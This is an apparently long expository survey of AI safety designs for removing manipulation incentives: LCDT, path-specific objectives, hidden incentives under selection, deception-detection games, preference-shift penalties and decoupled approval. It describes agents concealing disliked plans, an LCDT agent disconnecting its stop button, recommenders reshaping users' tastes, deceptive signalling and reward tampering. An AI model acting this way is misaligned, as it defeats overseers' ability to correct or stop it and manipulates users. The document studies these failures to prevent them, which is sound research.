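Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, analysed LCDT in a comment on the post. He saw it as another case of the approach in his own designs, where an AI chooses its actions in a model that deliberately differs from the real world. In terms of causal influence diagrams, he explained, the edit removes the agent's instrumental control incentives on other agents' later decisions.

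Holtman considered an LCDT agent in ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning. If a human in the agent's environment supplies the reward, the approval problem recurs at every step, and every policy, including a random one, scores equally well in the edited model. The agent therefore stops responding to its reward and is useless for practical work.

An LCDT agent may do very well if its reward comes from a sensor or from software that reads one. Holtman considered an agent surrounded by innocent bystanders. An ordinary agent might find that it can get more reward by tricking them into helping. The LCDT agent treats the bystanders as agents and loses much or all of its ability to predict how they would react to it, so it has much less reason to trick or control them.

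A robot carries parcels to a locker with a weight sensor that records each delivery. An ordinary maximiser might learn to block a corridor until somebody carries a parcel for it. An LCDT robot expects people to act the same way whatever it does, so it carries the parcels itself instead of blocking the corridor, and it won't ask anyone to hold the lift either.

However, a sensor isn't enough if it measures people's decisions. Software can count clicks on recommended videos, but each click depends on the user's choice, which an LCDT agent assumes it can't affect. Clicks would therefore give an LCDT recommender no reason to prefer one video to another. The design suits jobs in which a machine can measure success without waiting for anyone to react, but much of what people want from AI can't be measured that way.

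The parcel robot also ignores harm it causes by changing people's decisions. If it frightens residents so much that they stop using the corridor, its calculations leave out that effect. A designer could encode what the residents want as limits on speed or noise, measured by the robot's own instruments, but would have to think of each limit in advance.

### What the prior changes

LCDT requires a prior but doesn't specify how to choose it. Shimi and Hubinger note that the prior can affect a decision only when the agent and some later decision-maker both influence the same outcome, and the agent can influence that outcome without going through any other agent. They found that the prior made no difference in their test problems.

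The three-plan example does meet this condition, because the score depends both on the plan and on whether people stop it. As before, an equal chance of a stop leaves the plans in the same order. A small change makes the prior matter. Suppose that stopping either disliked plan halfway leaves a mess that costs 5 points:

| What the prior expects the agent to do | Assumed chance of a stop | Considerate | Disliked, open | Disliked, concealed |
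|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the considerate plan | 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 8.05 |
| Each plan equally often | 0.33 | 6 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Always the open plan | 0.9 | 0.9 | −3.5 | −3.55 |

If the prior assigns most of its probability to considerate behaviour, the agent assumes that people will probably leave it alone, so it chooses the open plan. Under either of the other priors, it chooses the considerate plan because of the risk of the mess. The designer can't simply require an accurate prior, because whenever the prior assigns all its probability to one plan, the agent chooses a different one.

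Holtman pointed out that LCDT does not specify whether the prior may take earlier events into account. He considered this freedom useful because designers could tune the prior, accepting less suppression of manipulation in exchange for better practical decisions, or the reverse. A well-informed prior lets the agent predict fairly accurately what people will do. It also lets the agent infer what people expect from it, which the agent can exploit by doing something else.

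Holtman illustrated this with a robot footballer that shoots best to the left. With a realistic prior, the robot predicts that the goalkeeper will expect a shot to the left, so it may gain by shooting right. A random prior removes that advantage. Holtman accepted a correction to the example: a goalkeeper who has to move before the shot isn't reacting to it, so there is no causal arrow from the shot to the goalkeeper's move to delete. The prior matters only over repeated shots, when the goalkeeper learns from earlier ones. It is also doubtful that an unexpected shot counts as deception.

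The prior also determines whether the agent makes long-term plans. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that takes the first step towards a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to take the next one. The agent is preparing for a later decision that it takes as given, not trying to influence it. If the agent loses 1 point by taking the first step and gains 5 if the factory is finished, it expects a net gain from starting when the prior gives more than a 20 per cent chance of finishing.

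A commenter pointed out that if the agent's prior is that it will do nothing after its present decision, it won't start any plan with more than one step. That seems safe, but it also rules out gathering information or thinking a problem through in stages, because those are plans too. At the other extreme, if the prior is that the agent will go on deciding much as it does now, it will plan for the long term again. Shimi said he didn't know where the prior should come from. Holtman expected LCDT to badly impair planning on ordinary tasks with many steps, though how badly would depend on the prior.

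### The case for simulators

Shimi and Hubinger want an LCDT agent to predict faithfully what some other system would do, and don't expect people to use it as an assistant. Their main example of such a system is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined person who answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Some researchers hope this arrangement would combine human values with much greater ability.

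The agent scores well if its answer matches the one that HCH would give. No other agent's decision affects how its answer is compared with HCH's, so LCDT deletes no causal link that matters to the score, and the agent tries to predict correctly. People's wants then affect the answer through the person that the agent simulates. Nobody has to write those wants down, and the agent doesn't need anyone's approval.

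An ordinary CDT agent that can alter its own model of HCH could cheat at this task by making the model easier to predict, for instance by having the simulated people always give the same answer. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect the simulated people's decisions or its own later ones, so it has no reason to rewrite them or itself. Shimi added that it wouldn't choose its answers to make future ones easier to predict. That would be an advantage in a language model that imitates many different people, because the model would have no reason to steer its user.

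An agent that faithfully simulates HCH also copies its flaws, so if HCH would deceive people, the agent will give deceptive answers. Hubinger was fairly confident that HCH is a good target, while Shimi was less convinced that it wouldn't be deceptive. Holtman worried that small errors in the model of a human would grow as simulated humans consulted each other. Shimi replied that even a simulator of a deceiver has no incentive to hide how its simulation works, which might make it easier for researchers to inspect, though he called this a very small comfort.

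### A kite that is and isn't there

Joe Collman argued in comments on the post that LCDT gives the agent an incoherent picture of the world. In his example, a person is flying a kite, and the agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. The person can steer the kite left, steer it right or wave their arms angrily. The agent must assume that burning the kite doesn't change the chances of these three actions. It could therefore be 99 per cent certain that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent certain that the person is still flying it.

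Holtman agreed that this is strange but didn't think it would make the agent break down. A causal model can still calculate a score for burning the kite by simulating the person making the motions of flying it with nothing on the string. He worried that bad predictions can lead to bad decisions, but thought some inaccuracy was worth accepting if it removed a dangerous incentive.

Collman found that the agent's choices can also depend on how somebody draws the diagram, even when the diagrams describe the same computer. Suppose the agent could delete itself to free some computer memory. It assumes that its later self will keep producing the same output regardless. If an arrow runs directly from the deletion to the free memory, deletion looks like a good idea. If the path runs through the later self's use of memory, and the diagram treats that use as part of an agent, deletion appears to free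 nothing.

Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it arises only at the moment of decision and doesn't affect what the agent learns. He said that if the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where developers can correct it. Collman answered that an LCDT agent would accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their decisions in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. He expected it to behave unacceptably in almost any task where it could affect people, and couldn't see how training would find a version that behaved well. Collman's objection seems right for agents that act directly in the world. Hubinger again replied that the agent should imitate HCH, which wouldn't delete itself, so the defence of LCDT depends heavily on simulation.

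### Finding the agents

According to Shimi and Hubinger, LCDT's guarantees hold only if the diagram labels the right things as agents. An AI could model a person as a collection of cells and signals, none of which is an agent. It would then have no decision to treat as beyond its influence, and could manipulate the person as freely as it adjusts a machine. One commenter imagined the AI reasoning that it can't influence an agent but has found some useful inputs to a biological neural network.

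Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a model trained on human writing would learn the idea of an agent by itself, since the texts use it constantly. They also suggested training the AI to copy how people attribute intentions, because people tend to see too many agents rather than too few. Seeing too many is the safer error, but every mistaken label gives the AI one more thing it assumes it can't affect. For example, if it labels a company's accounting software as an agent, it sees no reason to send an invoice.

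Holtman thought that even imperfect labels would suppress some manipulation. He also noted that a learned model may represent the people and furniture in a room as a single variable, which designers would have to split before they could label anything.

Collman used the same requirement against the simulator proposal. A simulation that gives the same response as a person in every situation behaves like an agent, so a test that catches all agents should label it as one. The LCDT agent would then assume that it can't change what happens inside its own simulation. Suppose that giving one simulated helper a more detailed memory would improve the final answer. The agent would expect no improvement, because the memory would improve the answer only through the helper's decisions, which the agent assumes it can't affect.

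Hubinger conceded that this was "a real concern", but replied that an LCDT agent would look for ways to predict HCH without running anything that counts as an agent. That would be safer than creating agents inside a computer, though he acknowledged that it might be impossible to do efficiently. He hoped that better methods for splitting a decision into smaller computations would show the AI which parts to label. Without such a method, a narrow definition of an agent lets the AI manipulate people it fails to recognise as agents, while a broad one prevents it from running the simulation that was supposed to make it useful.

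### Leaving the decision alone and changing its effect

An LCDT agent ignores its influence on people's decisions but still accounts for its influence on the results of those decisions. Collman described a person who is about to press one of two buttons. The agent calculates no benefit from persuading them to press the other one. But it can swap the wires so that the button they were going to press serves its objective.

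The same argument applies to a stop button. In the original three-plan example with equal prior probabilities, the agent assumes a one in three chance that people will press the button, so it values the open plan at 6.67. If it disconnects the button first, it assumes people are just as likely to press it, but pressing it does nothing, so the plan is worth 10. An LCDT agent therefore gains 3.33 points by disconnecting the button. It doesn't try to talk people out of stopping it, but it has a strong incentive to make their attempts fail. By contrast, an AI with utility indifference wouldn't give up anything to disconnect the button, and tailcalled's AI would lose a point by doing so.

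Shimi said that he hadn't thought of this kind of case. His first reaction was that it is open misbehaviour, not deception, because the agent has no reason to hide what it has done to the wires, so developers would see it in training. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide it, but pointed out that it has no reason to reveal it either. Training would remove only the tricks that developers noticed. LCDT therefore shouldn't be the only protection for a stop button. Developers could also score the agent for keeping the button connected, which a machine can check without asking anyone.

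### Allowing influence through one other agent

Because cutting every path has such large drawbacks, a designer might want to let the agent assume it has a little influence. Shimi and Hubinger considered a series of rules called LCDT[$N$], which cut a path only after it has passed through $N$ other decisions. LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and as $N$ grows the rule approaches CDT.

Even LCDT[1] fails the tests. It deliberately gives wrong answers in iterated imitation, doesn't always misbehave openly in the training game, and modifies itself in most of the problems that allow it. A version of iterated imitation with only two rounds shows why. The path from the agent's first answer to the prize passes through only one other decision, the last human's. If the agent may count that path, a wrong first answer loses 1 point but raises the chance of the prize from a half to certainty, so the agent fails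 on purpose whenever the prize is worth more than 2 points. In the three-plan example, people's decision to stop the AI is likewise the only decision between the plan and the score, so an LCDT[1] agent again takes the true chances of a stop into account and chooses to conceal.

LCDT[1] restores the agent's interest in human approval, because approval also depends on one person's decision. But good and misleading answers both win approval through that decision, so a rule based on the number of agents on a path can't allow one kind of answer and exclude the other.

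Shimi and Hubinger's other variants did no better. In one, the agent assumes that nobody's decisions affect anybody else's, so it can't predict people who consult each other, as they do in HCH. In two more, the agent assumes that everyone else will act to give it the lowest possible score, with or without knowing what it has done. Shimi and Hubinger doubted that such an agent would get much done. None of the variants distinguishes causal paths by what they pass through inside a person, such as their lasting preferences or their judgement of a single result. A designer would have to choose which paths to cut on that basis to keep some of the incentive to please.

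## Rewarding only the effects that bypass users' preferences

A streaming service can keep its customers by recommending films they enjoy, or by shaping their tastes until they watch whatever is cheapest to supply. An LCDT agent ignores both effects, because both pass through customers' decisions. *Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, exclude fewer effects. The designer marks one part of the world, such as users' preferences, and the AI gets credit only for effects that don't pass through it. The AI still gains from satisfying customers if they come back for a reason other than changed tastes.

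### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning that a reward for it is hard to write, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs meet both conditions. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its recommender should encourage, and a recommender with an incentive to change those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

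A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of people's beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one. A good rule may be impossible to enforce, since an AI that can alter the device that computes its reward can also delete the penalty for altering it. Sometimes the law forbids the reward. For example, a trading program that deliberately moves a share's price may be committing market manipulation. An organisation may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

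Taking away an AI's reason to influence a delicate state protects people only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. It also borrows computing's distinction between protection from accidents and protection from attack. A program that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their files provides only the first. Path-specific objectives suit things that are already safe from accidents but not from attack.

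Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and hear arguments from many directions. Nobody can prove that something is stable by trying every innocent action, though one harmful accident is enough to prove that it is unstable.

### The objective

Let $Z$ be the delicate state, $a$ the action that the AI is considering and $\bar{a}$ a default action. An ordinary maximiser chooses $a$ to maximise

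$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_a}\right],$$

where $Z_a$ is the delicate state that would result from $a$. An AI with a path-specific objective maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}\right].$$

It works out everything else that follows from its action, but replaces the delicate state with what that state would have been under the default. In the causal diagram, this deletes the arrows that lead into future delicate states from the AI's action and from the other things the action affects. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the score, so by the path criterion the AI has no incentive to control that state. (The full definition also subtracts the score of the default action, but this is the same for every $a$ and doesn't affect the choice.)

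A made-up example shows why it matters which paths the designer cuts. A recommender serves a user today and, if the user comes back, again tomorrow. It chooses among three feeds and scores a point per click. By default, the user would come back with probability 0.5 and click five times.

| Feed | Clicks today | Chance of return | Clicks tomorrow after a return | Ordinary score | Score with preferences held at the default | Score with preferences and return held at the default |
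|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Habit-forming | 4 | 0.7 | 12 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Clickbait | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |

The ordinary maximiser picks the habit-forming feed because the user will want far more of it tomorrow. With preferences held at the default, the recommender predicts only five clicks tomorrow from any user who returns, so it picks the useful feed. It still has an incentive to please the user, who might not return otherwise. If the designer also holds the chance of return fixed, the recommender loses that incentive and picks clickbait.

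This objective depends on what people want in two ways. It uses the default preferences to determine which of tomorrow's clicks count, a form of explicit encoding, and it still rewards the system for good service through the user's decision to return.

### Choosing the default

The paper gives three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been:

- With a *policy baseline*, the designer picks a policy they trust, such as recommending articles at random, and simulates how users' preferences would change under it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled method, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
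- With a *state baseline*, the designer writes a rule for how preferences change by themselves. This requires knowing how they normally develop.
- With a *fixed state*, the designer freezes preferences at a recorded value. This is the simplest method and works if preferences wouldn't have changed much anyway.

If the designer of a child's recommender holds the child's tastes fixed at age eight, the AI will plan years ahead as if the child will always want the same cartoons. A state baseline can instead allow for the child growing up, but only if somebody knows how a child's tastes normally change with age.

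Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on anything the AI's action affects. If the designer updated the default from a survey of users who had seen the recommendations, the AI could change the default by changing those users' preferences, and would again have an incentive to do so.

Real-world experiments can't in general measure a path-specific effect that lasts more than one step. Suppose a recommendation affects how often a user visits. Frequent visits produce clicks directly, which the designer wants to count, but they also change the user's tastes, and the designer wants to exclude the effect of that change. Calculating the objective requires knowing how many clicks a user would make if they visited as often as the recommendation causes them to, while their tastes developed as if they had visited only as often as under the default. A trial can give the recommendation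 to one group and the default to another, but no user can visit at both rates at once. This problem doesn't arise over a single step, because the action affects the user's tastes and the rest of the world through separate arrows in the causal diagram.

In a simulation, designers can compute the effect by running the same user twice and combining the results. They can also compute it from real data if they make extra assumptions about how the two cases relate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as the AI's action can't influence the estimate. But if the estimate is poor, the AI serves imaginary users who differ from the real ones.

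### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on a small task in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is slow and earns the agent only 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can't get past without barging them into a river. Barging earns nothing by itself. The designers treat the person's position as the delicate state.

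An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state method, so it plans as if the person will stay put whatever it does. Under that assumption barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1 point. The researchers also scored both agents with a corrected reward, not used in training, that subtracts 11 for barging. With this reward the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

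If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. It uses the person's position as information but did not aim to change it. In a variation, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident and then walked through the gap. Its average reward rose to 1.43, while its corrected score fell to 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful, because once the person is in the river, refusing the short path only makes the outcome worse.

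With the same numbers, a developer could bring the incentive back by mistake. Suppose the developer trains several path-specific agents and keeps the one with the highest ordinary reward. The agent that sometimes slips earns 1.43 and the one that never slips earns 1, so the developer keeps the one that slips. Repeated often enough, this selects for barging, even though no agent planned to barge.

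### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Experiments had already shown that selection can have this effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems trained to maximize only their immediate reward, such as a recommender trained to predict the next click. Such a system can benefit later from changing its users, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *hidden* because the system behaves as if it weren't there.

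They found that *population-based training* can reveal it. In this method, developers train many copies of a system at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to make its surroundings easier will do better later, so its behavior spreads through the population.

The clearest test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so an agent that cares only about the current round should never cooperate. Agents with ordinary training almost always passed this test, but large populations under population-based training often learned to cooperate. Cooperation is harmless in the game, but a recommender that shapes its users' tastes to get more clicks later is also giving up immediate reward for future reward.

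One standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed even without a population. It estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although its training counted only immediate rewards. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

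Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Developers run several copies of the environment and move every agent to a different copy after each step. An agent that invests in its surroundings then leaves the benefit to the next agent, so selection no longer favours agents that invest. In the game, this brought cooperation down almost to the level of ordinary training. In the worst case, a population of ten with selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

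However, context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues explain this result by treating context swapping as a rough policy baseline, in which the other environments stand in for what would have happened by default. Those environments become poor substitutes as they drift apart over time. Each agent also eventually returns to an environment it has changed, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

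### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues then tried path-specific objectives in the same news simulation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article and runs for 2,000 steps. At each step, a recommender sees a sample of users, picks a type of article for each and earns a point for every click. Users who click become more loyal and appear more often in later samples. By assumption, users also become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The recommenders are small neural networks, and every ten steps the training replaces the worst with copies of the best.

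The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and changed the score that decides which recommenders survive. The new score counted the clicks users would have made with default preferences, rather than the clicks they actually made. One version froze preferences at their starting values, another simulated how they would develop under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

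Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. The change had little effect on accuracy and lengthened training by less than 15 per cent. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

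None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it repeatedly shows each user the same topic. In the paper's terms, these preferences are delicate but not stable, so removing the incentive to shift them can't keep them safe. How far this applies to real readers depends on whether their tastes shift as easily as the simulated users' did, which the experiment assumed.

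Farquhar and colleagues left users' loyalty out of the delicate state because they thought a recommender shouldn't try to influence what users like but may win their loyalty with a good service. Loyalties changed at about the same rate with path-specific objectives as without them. Satisfied users came back and clicked again, so the recommender still had a reason to serve them well.

The loyalty path also has a drawback. Some users are easier to predict than others, so a recommender can raise its score by keeping the predictable ones and letting the rest leave. In the original simulation by Krueger and colleagues, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps. A designer who permits the loyalty path must either accept this behavior or add a separate reward for serving everybody.

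### When pleasing and manipulating share a path

A path-specific objective can separate pleasing users from manipulating them if the two affect the score through different variables. In the news simulation they do, because the programmers represented loyalty and taste as separate variables. But a real person may return to an app every evening because it is good or because they have developed a compulsion, and the company's records would show loyalty in either case. If the designer lets the objective count every effect that passes through return visits, it also rewards the AI for creating compulsion.

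Sometimes the AI can do its job only by influencing the person. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares the two situations in a pair of small games. In one game, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It prefers to defend its position if it is strong and to retreat if it is weak. An attacker, who can see the defender's action but not its strength, attacks if the defender retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action it prefers.

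A defender that always defends averages 2.9 points, but it deceives the attacker whenever it is weak. An honest defender, which retreats when it is weak, averages 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues trained the defender as if its move couldn't affect the attacker's decision. Its move then affected only the point it earned for doing what suits its strength, so it learned the honest policy. This lowered its score by only a tenth of a point, because it earned the point for retreating when weak whatever the attacker did.

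In the other game, an agent sees a number and sends a signal to a player who must bet on it. The agent scores when the player bets correctly, but one time in ten it can score more by misleading the player. Its reward depends entirely on the player's bet, so when the researchers cut the path from the signal to the bet, every signal was equally good and the agent learned nothing.

Another method, *shielding*, did better here. It checks each new policy for deception and accepts only those that pass. Roughly, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally influences their decision and they hold a false belief that the agent doesn't share. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. However, shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and the researchers checked every possible situation, which was possible only because the games were tiny. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni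 and colleagues, 2023) reports using results from the same theory to reduce deception in both language models and reinforcement learning agents.

A chatbot that explains, teaches or advises is much more like the signalling game than the war game, because its value lies almost entirely in what users understand and decide afterwards. If the designer doesn't reward effects that pass through users' beliefs, the chatbot has no incentive to explain things well. If the designer excludes only effects that pass through users' lasting preferences, the chatbot can still gain by misleading them about facts, as the chatbots trained on simulated users did when they hid booking errors.

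Even the narrower restriction leaves some good work unrewarded. A person may ask an AI to help them learn to enjoy exercise or classical music. Success would mean changing the person's preferences, so a path-specific AI with preferences as its delicate state would get no credit for it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is ethically complicated. They also list practical obstacles, including the difficulty of dividing the real world into variables and of observing psychological states such as beliefs.

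### Influence without an incentive

The preference drift in the news simulation was an easily visible side effect. In other cases, an AI without a control incentive can behave almost exactly like one with it. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman examined Carey and colleagues' early version of the idea, in which a recommender chooses posts according to what users *would* click if their opinions hadn't changed. They applied it to a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons to players.

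The game matches a new player with a more skilled opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference and buys it. Armstrong and Gorman suppose that the game sells a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that works no better, and that the player knows this at first. An ordinary AI arranges for the player to lose to an opponent with the flashy sword. An AI scored on what the player would buy with their *original* opinion of the weapons expects them to choose the cheaper longsword whichever match it arranges. The method works in this example because the AI has no reason to prefer the manipulative match.

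They then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces, but also starts to learn how to fight with one. The match changes the player's skill as well as their opinion, and the designer has marked only the opinion as off limits. To score this match, the AI has to estimate what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still thought the two weapons equal. It has no data on such players, because everyone who faces a mace changes in both ways.

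Two explanations fit the AI's data equally well. Players may buy the mace because they overrate it, or because they have learned how to use it. If the AI has learned the second explanation, it uses skill as a proxy for opinion. It then predicts that a player with the original opinion would still buy the mace, so it arranges the manipulative match as before, even though the designer has excluded effects that work through opinion.

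With enough data, the AI may find a few players who learned about maces without changing their opinion. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then decide how to treat all players based on the behaviour of a few artists. They conclude that when the delicate variable shares information with variables that still count, the method may leave the manipulation in place or make the AI unpredictable.

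This failure comes from estimating the objective incorrectly. An AI with the right causal model would know that opinion drives the purchases and would have no reason to push the mace. But the missing evidence concerns a combination of circumstances that never occurs, which is also why path-specific effects are hard to measure in general. Designers therefore can't count on more data to solve the problem.

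In the comments, researchers behind the original design agreed that the AI may still influence people's opinions as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were specifically trying to manipulate the variable.

Another commenter gave an example where removing the incentive to influence users' tastes helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves. The user clicks on any cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. An AI that ignores its effect on the user's tastes treats every panda post as having a 0.4 chance of a click, which gives an average of about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. The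 commenter added, however, that if every available post changes people's opinions, the site will change them whichever posts it shows.

### Is indifference itself manipulative?

These objections concern the path that the designer cuts, but the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, casts doubt on the paths left open. He defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose means aren't chosen in order to show people reasons. A manipulator uses whatever works, even a good argument, as when a politician argues rationally only because it seems the best way to win votes. Klenk's main example from technology is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos that keep people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch them.

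On this view, a path-specific recommender can still manipulate people. It has no incentive to change their preferences, but it still selects headlines for the clicks they get, and nothing in its objective restricts how the headlines get them.

In Klenk's "indifference view", a manipulator is indifferent to whether its influence gives people reasons, whereas designers make a path-specific AI indifferent to what happens to people's preferences. Klenk also requires the influence to have a function, so purely accidental drift wouldn't count as manipulation. On his account, path-specific objectives could therefore remove one kind of manipulation, namely influence whose function is to change preferences. But the account doesn't support the idea that indifference is enough to make an AI's influence acceptable.

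On Klenk's account, a designer would have to give the AI a positive reason to inform people. He suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. He admits that this comparison needs more work, and that too broad a test might count generative AI systems in general as manipulative.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Since removing the incentive doesn't prevent drift, a designer might measure the drift and penalise it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on users' past choices to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then rewarded recommenders for choices that users would find engaging under their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have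 developed under random recommendations.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences they could observe directly. The table shows the average total engagement by each standard for recommenders that plan one step ahead or for the long term:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
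| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty gets the most engagement, but shows users things that their earlier selves would not have enjoyed. Planning only one step ahead reduces this problem without solving it. The penalty reduces the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent and raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. A rise was to be expected, since the penalised recommender trained on the sum itself. The higher sum is evidence that the penalty works as intended, but not that users are better off. When the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users, the sum still reached 15.52, compared with 3.36 without the penalty.

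The penalty acts on the side effects that path-specific objectives ignore, but it also gives the AI a reason to hold people's preferences near the chosen standard. Krueger and colleagues had warned against confusing an incentive to preserve preferences with the lack of an incentive to change them. An AI with no incentive to change someone's preferences will let them change in response to a good argument, while an AI with an incentive to preserve them may get in the way. Carroll and colleagues agree that nobody should want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static, and they describe their standards as preliminary.

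*Constructive Alignment* goes further and calls preventing AI systems from influencing preferences "an implausible goal". It would let an AI pursue people's well-being within limits on how far it may shift their preferences and beliefs. It also distinguishes what the AI chooses from how designers present those choices. An endlessly scrolling page can change people's habits whatever objective the AI uses to select the articles.

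Users can also limit the influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations so that their preferences don't shift too much, and compares the resulting drift in opinions under different strategies. This defence doesn't need the platform's cooperation, but people have to notice that their tastes are changing.

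### Related methods for language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of path-specific objectives on a commercial recommender or a large language model in 2025 or 2026. Several recent methods for language models use similar reasoning to cut other causal links.

Some of them work on the *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings and then scores a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model can learn that people favour long or flattering answers and pass this preference on to the chatbot. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to make the score independent of such features. Ideally, developers would train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in, for example, length, but it is very hard to construct the answer that somebody would have written at half the length. The method therefore only requires that the score not vary with length overall, which is a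 weaker statistical condition. This could discard useful information if better answers do tend to be longer.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the part of the reward model's internal description of an answer that should determine the score from the rest. Training then strips the rest of anything that helps predict the reward. The method targets biases including length and sycophancy.

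If these methods succeed, a chatbot is not rewarded for flattery but is still rewarded for other qualities that raters like. Path-specific objectives aim for a similar separation, but they exclude effects that pass through the user's preferences, while these methods exclude qualities within the scoring system. Developers still have to know which qualities to exclude, and the reward model still learns from human ratings, so if a chatbot changes what its raters value, their later ratings will reflect the change.

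Other methods restrict how a chatbot uses information about the person it is talking to. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) aims for answers that stay the same when irrelevant details about the user change. If it worked, this restriction would have prevented the chatbot in the experiment from targeting susceptible users by whether they liked red or blue. However, a user's age or medical history may be relevant to good advice and also indicate that they are easy to mislead.

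In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) try to make a model's reports respond to evidence but not to pressure. In their tests, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence if the source is reliable and as pressure if it isn't. One of their techniques uses what the model would have reported in a neutral context as a reference point, much as a path-specific objective uses a default action. However, this technique protects the model's answers from the user's influence, whereas Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove the AI's incentive to influence the user.

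## Rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement

A path-specific objective needs an estimate of what users would have wanted by default. Other designs avoid needing this estimate by keeping a person's approval as the score. The AI still tries to please that person, but its designers prevent it from gaining anything by making later approval easier to get.

In these designs, an *overseer* rates each action by where it is likely to lead, as a chess coach might rate a move by how much it improves the position rather than by the piece it captures. Since the rating already takes the future into account, the AI can choose the action with the highest rating now without adding up later scores, which is a form of myopia.

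### Asking about an action the AI didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to increase the satisfaction they report. It may do this by changing the user, for instance by making them more inclined to give high ratings. Myopia alone doesn't prevent this, because an action can affect its own rating.

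Their remedy, *decoupled approval*, is to ask for feedback on a different action from the one the AI carries out. One version works as follows:

1. The AI observes its situation $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from its current policy. They may happen to be the same.
3. It carries out $a$.
4. The overseer rates $k$. The effects of $a$ may alter this rating before the AI receives it.
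5. The training adjusts the probability of $k$ in proportion to the rating.

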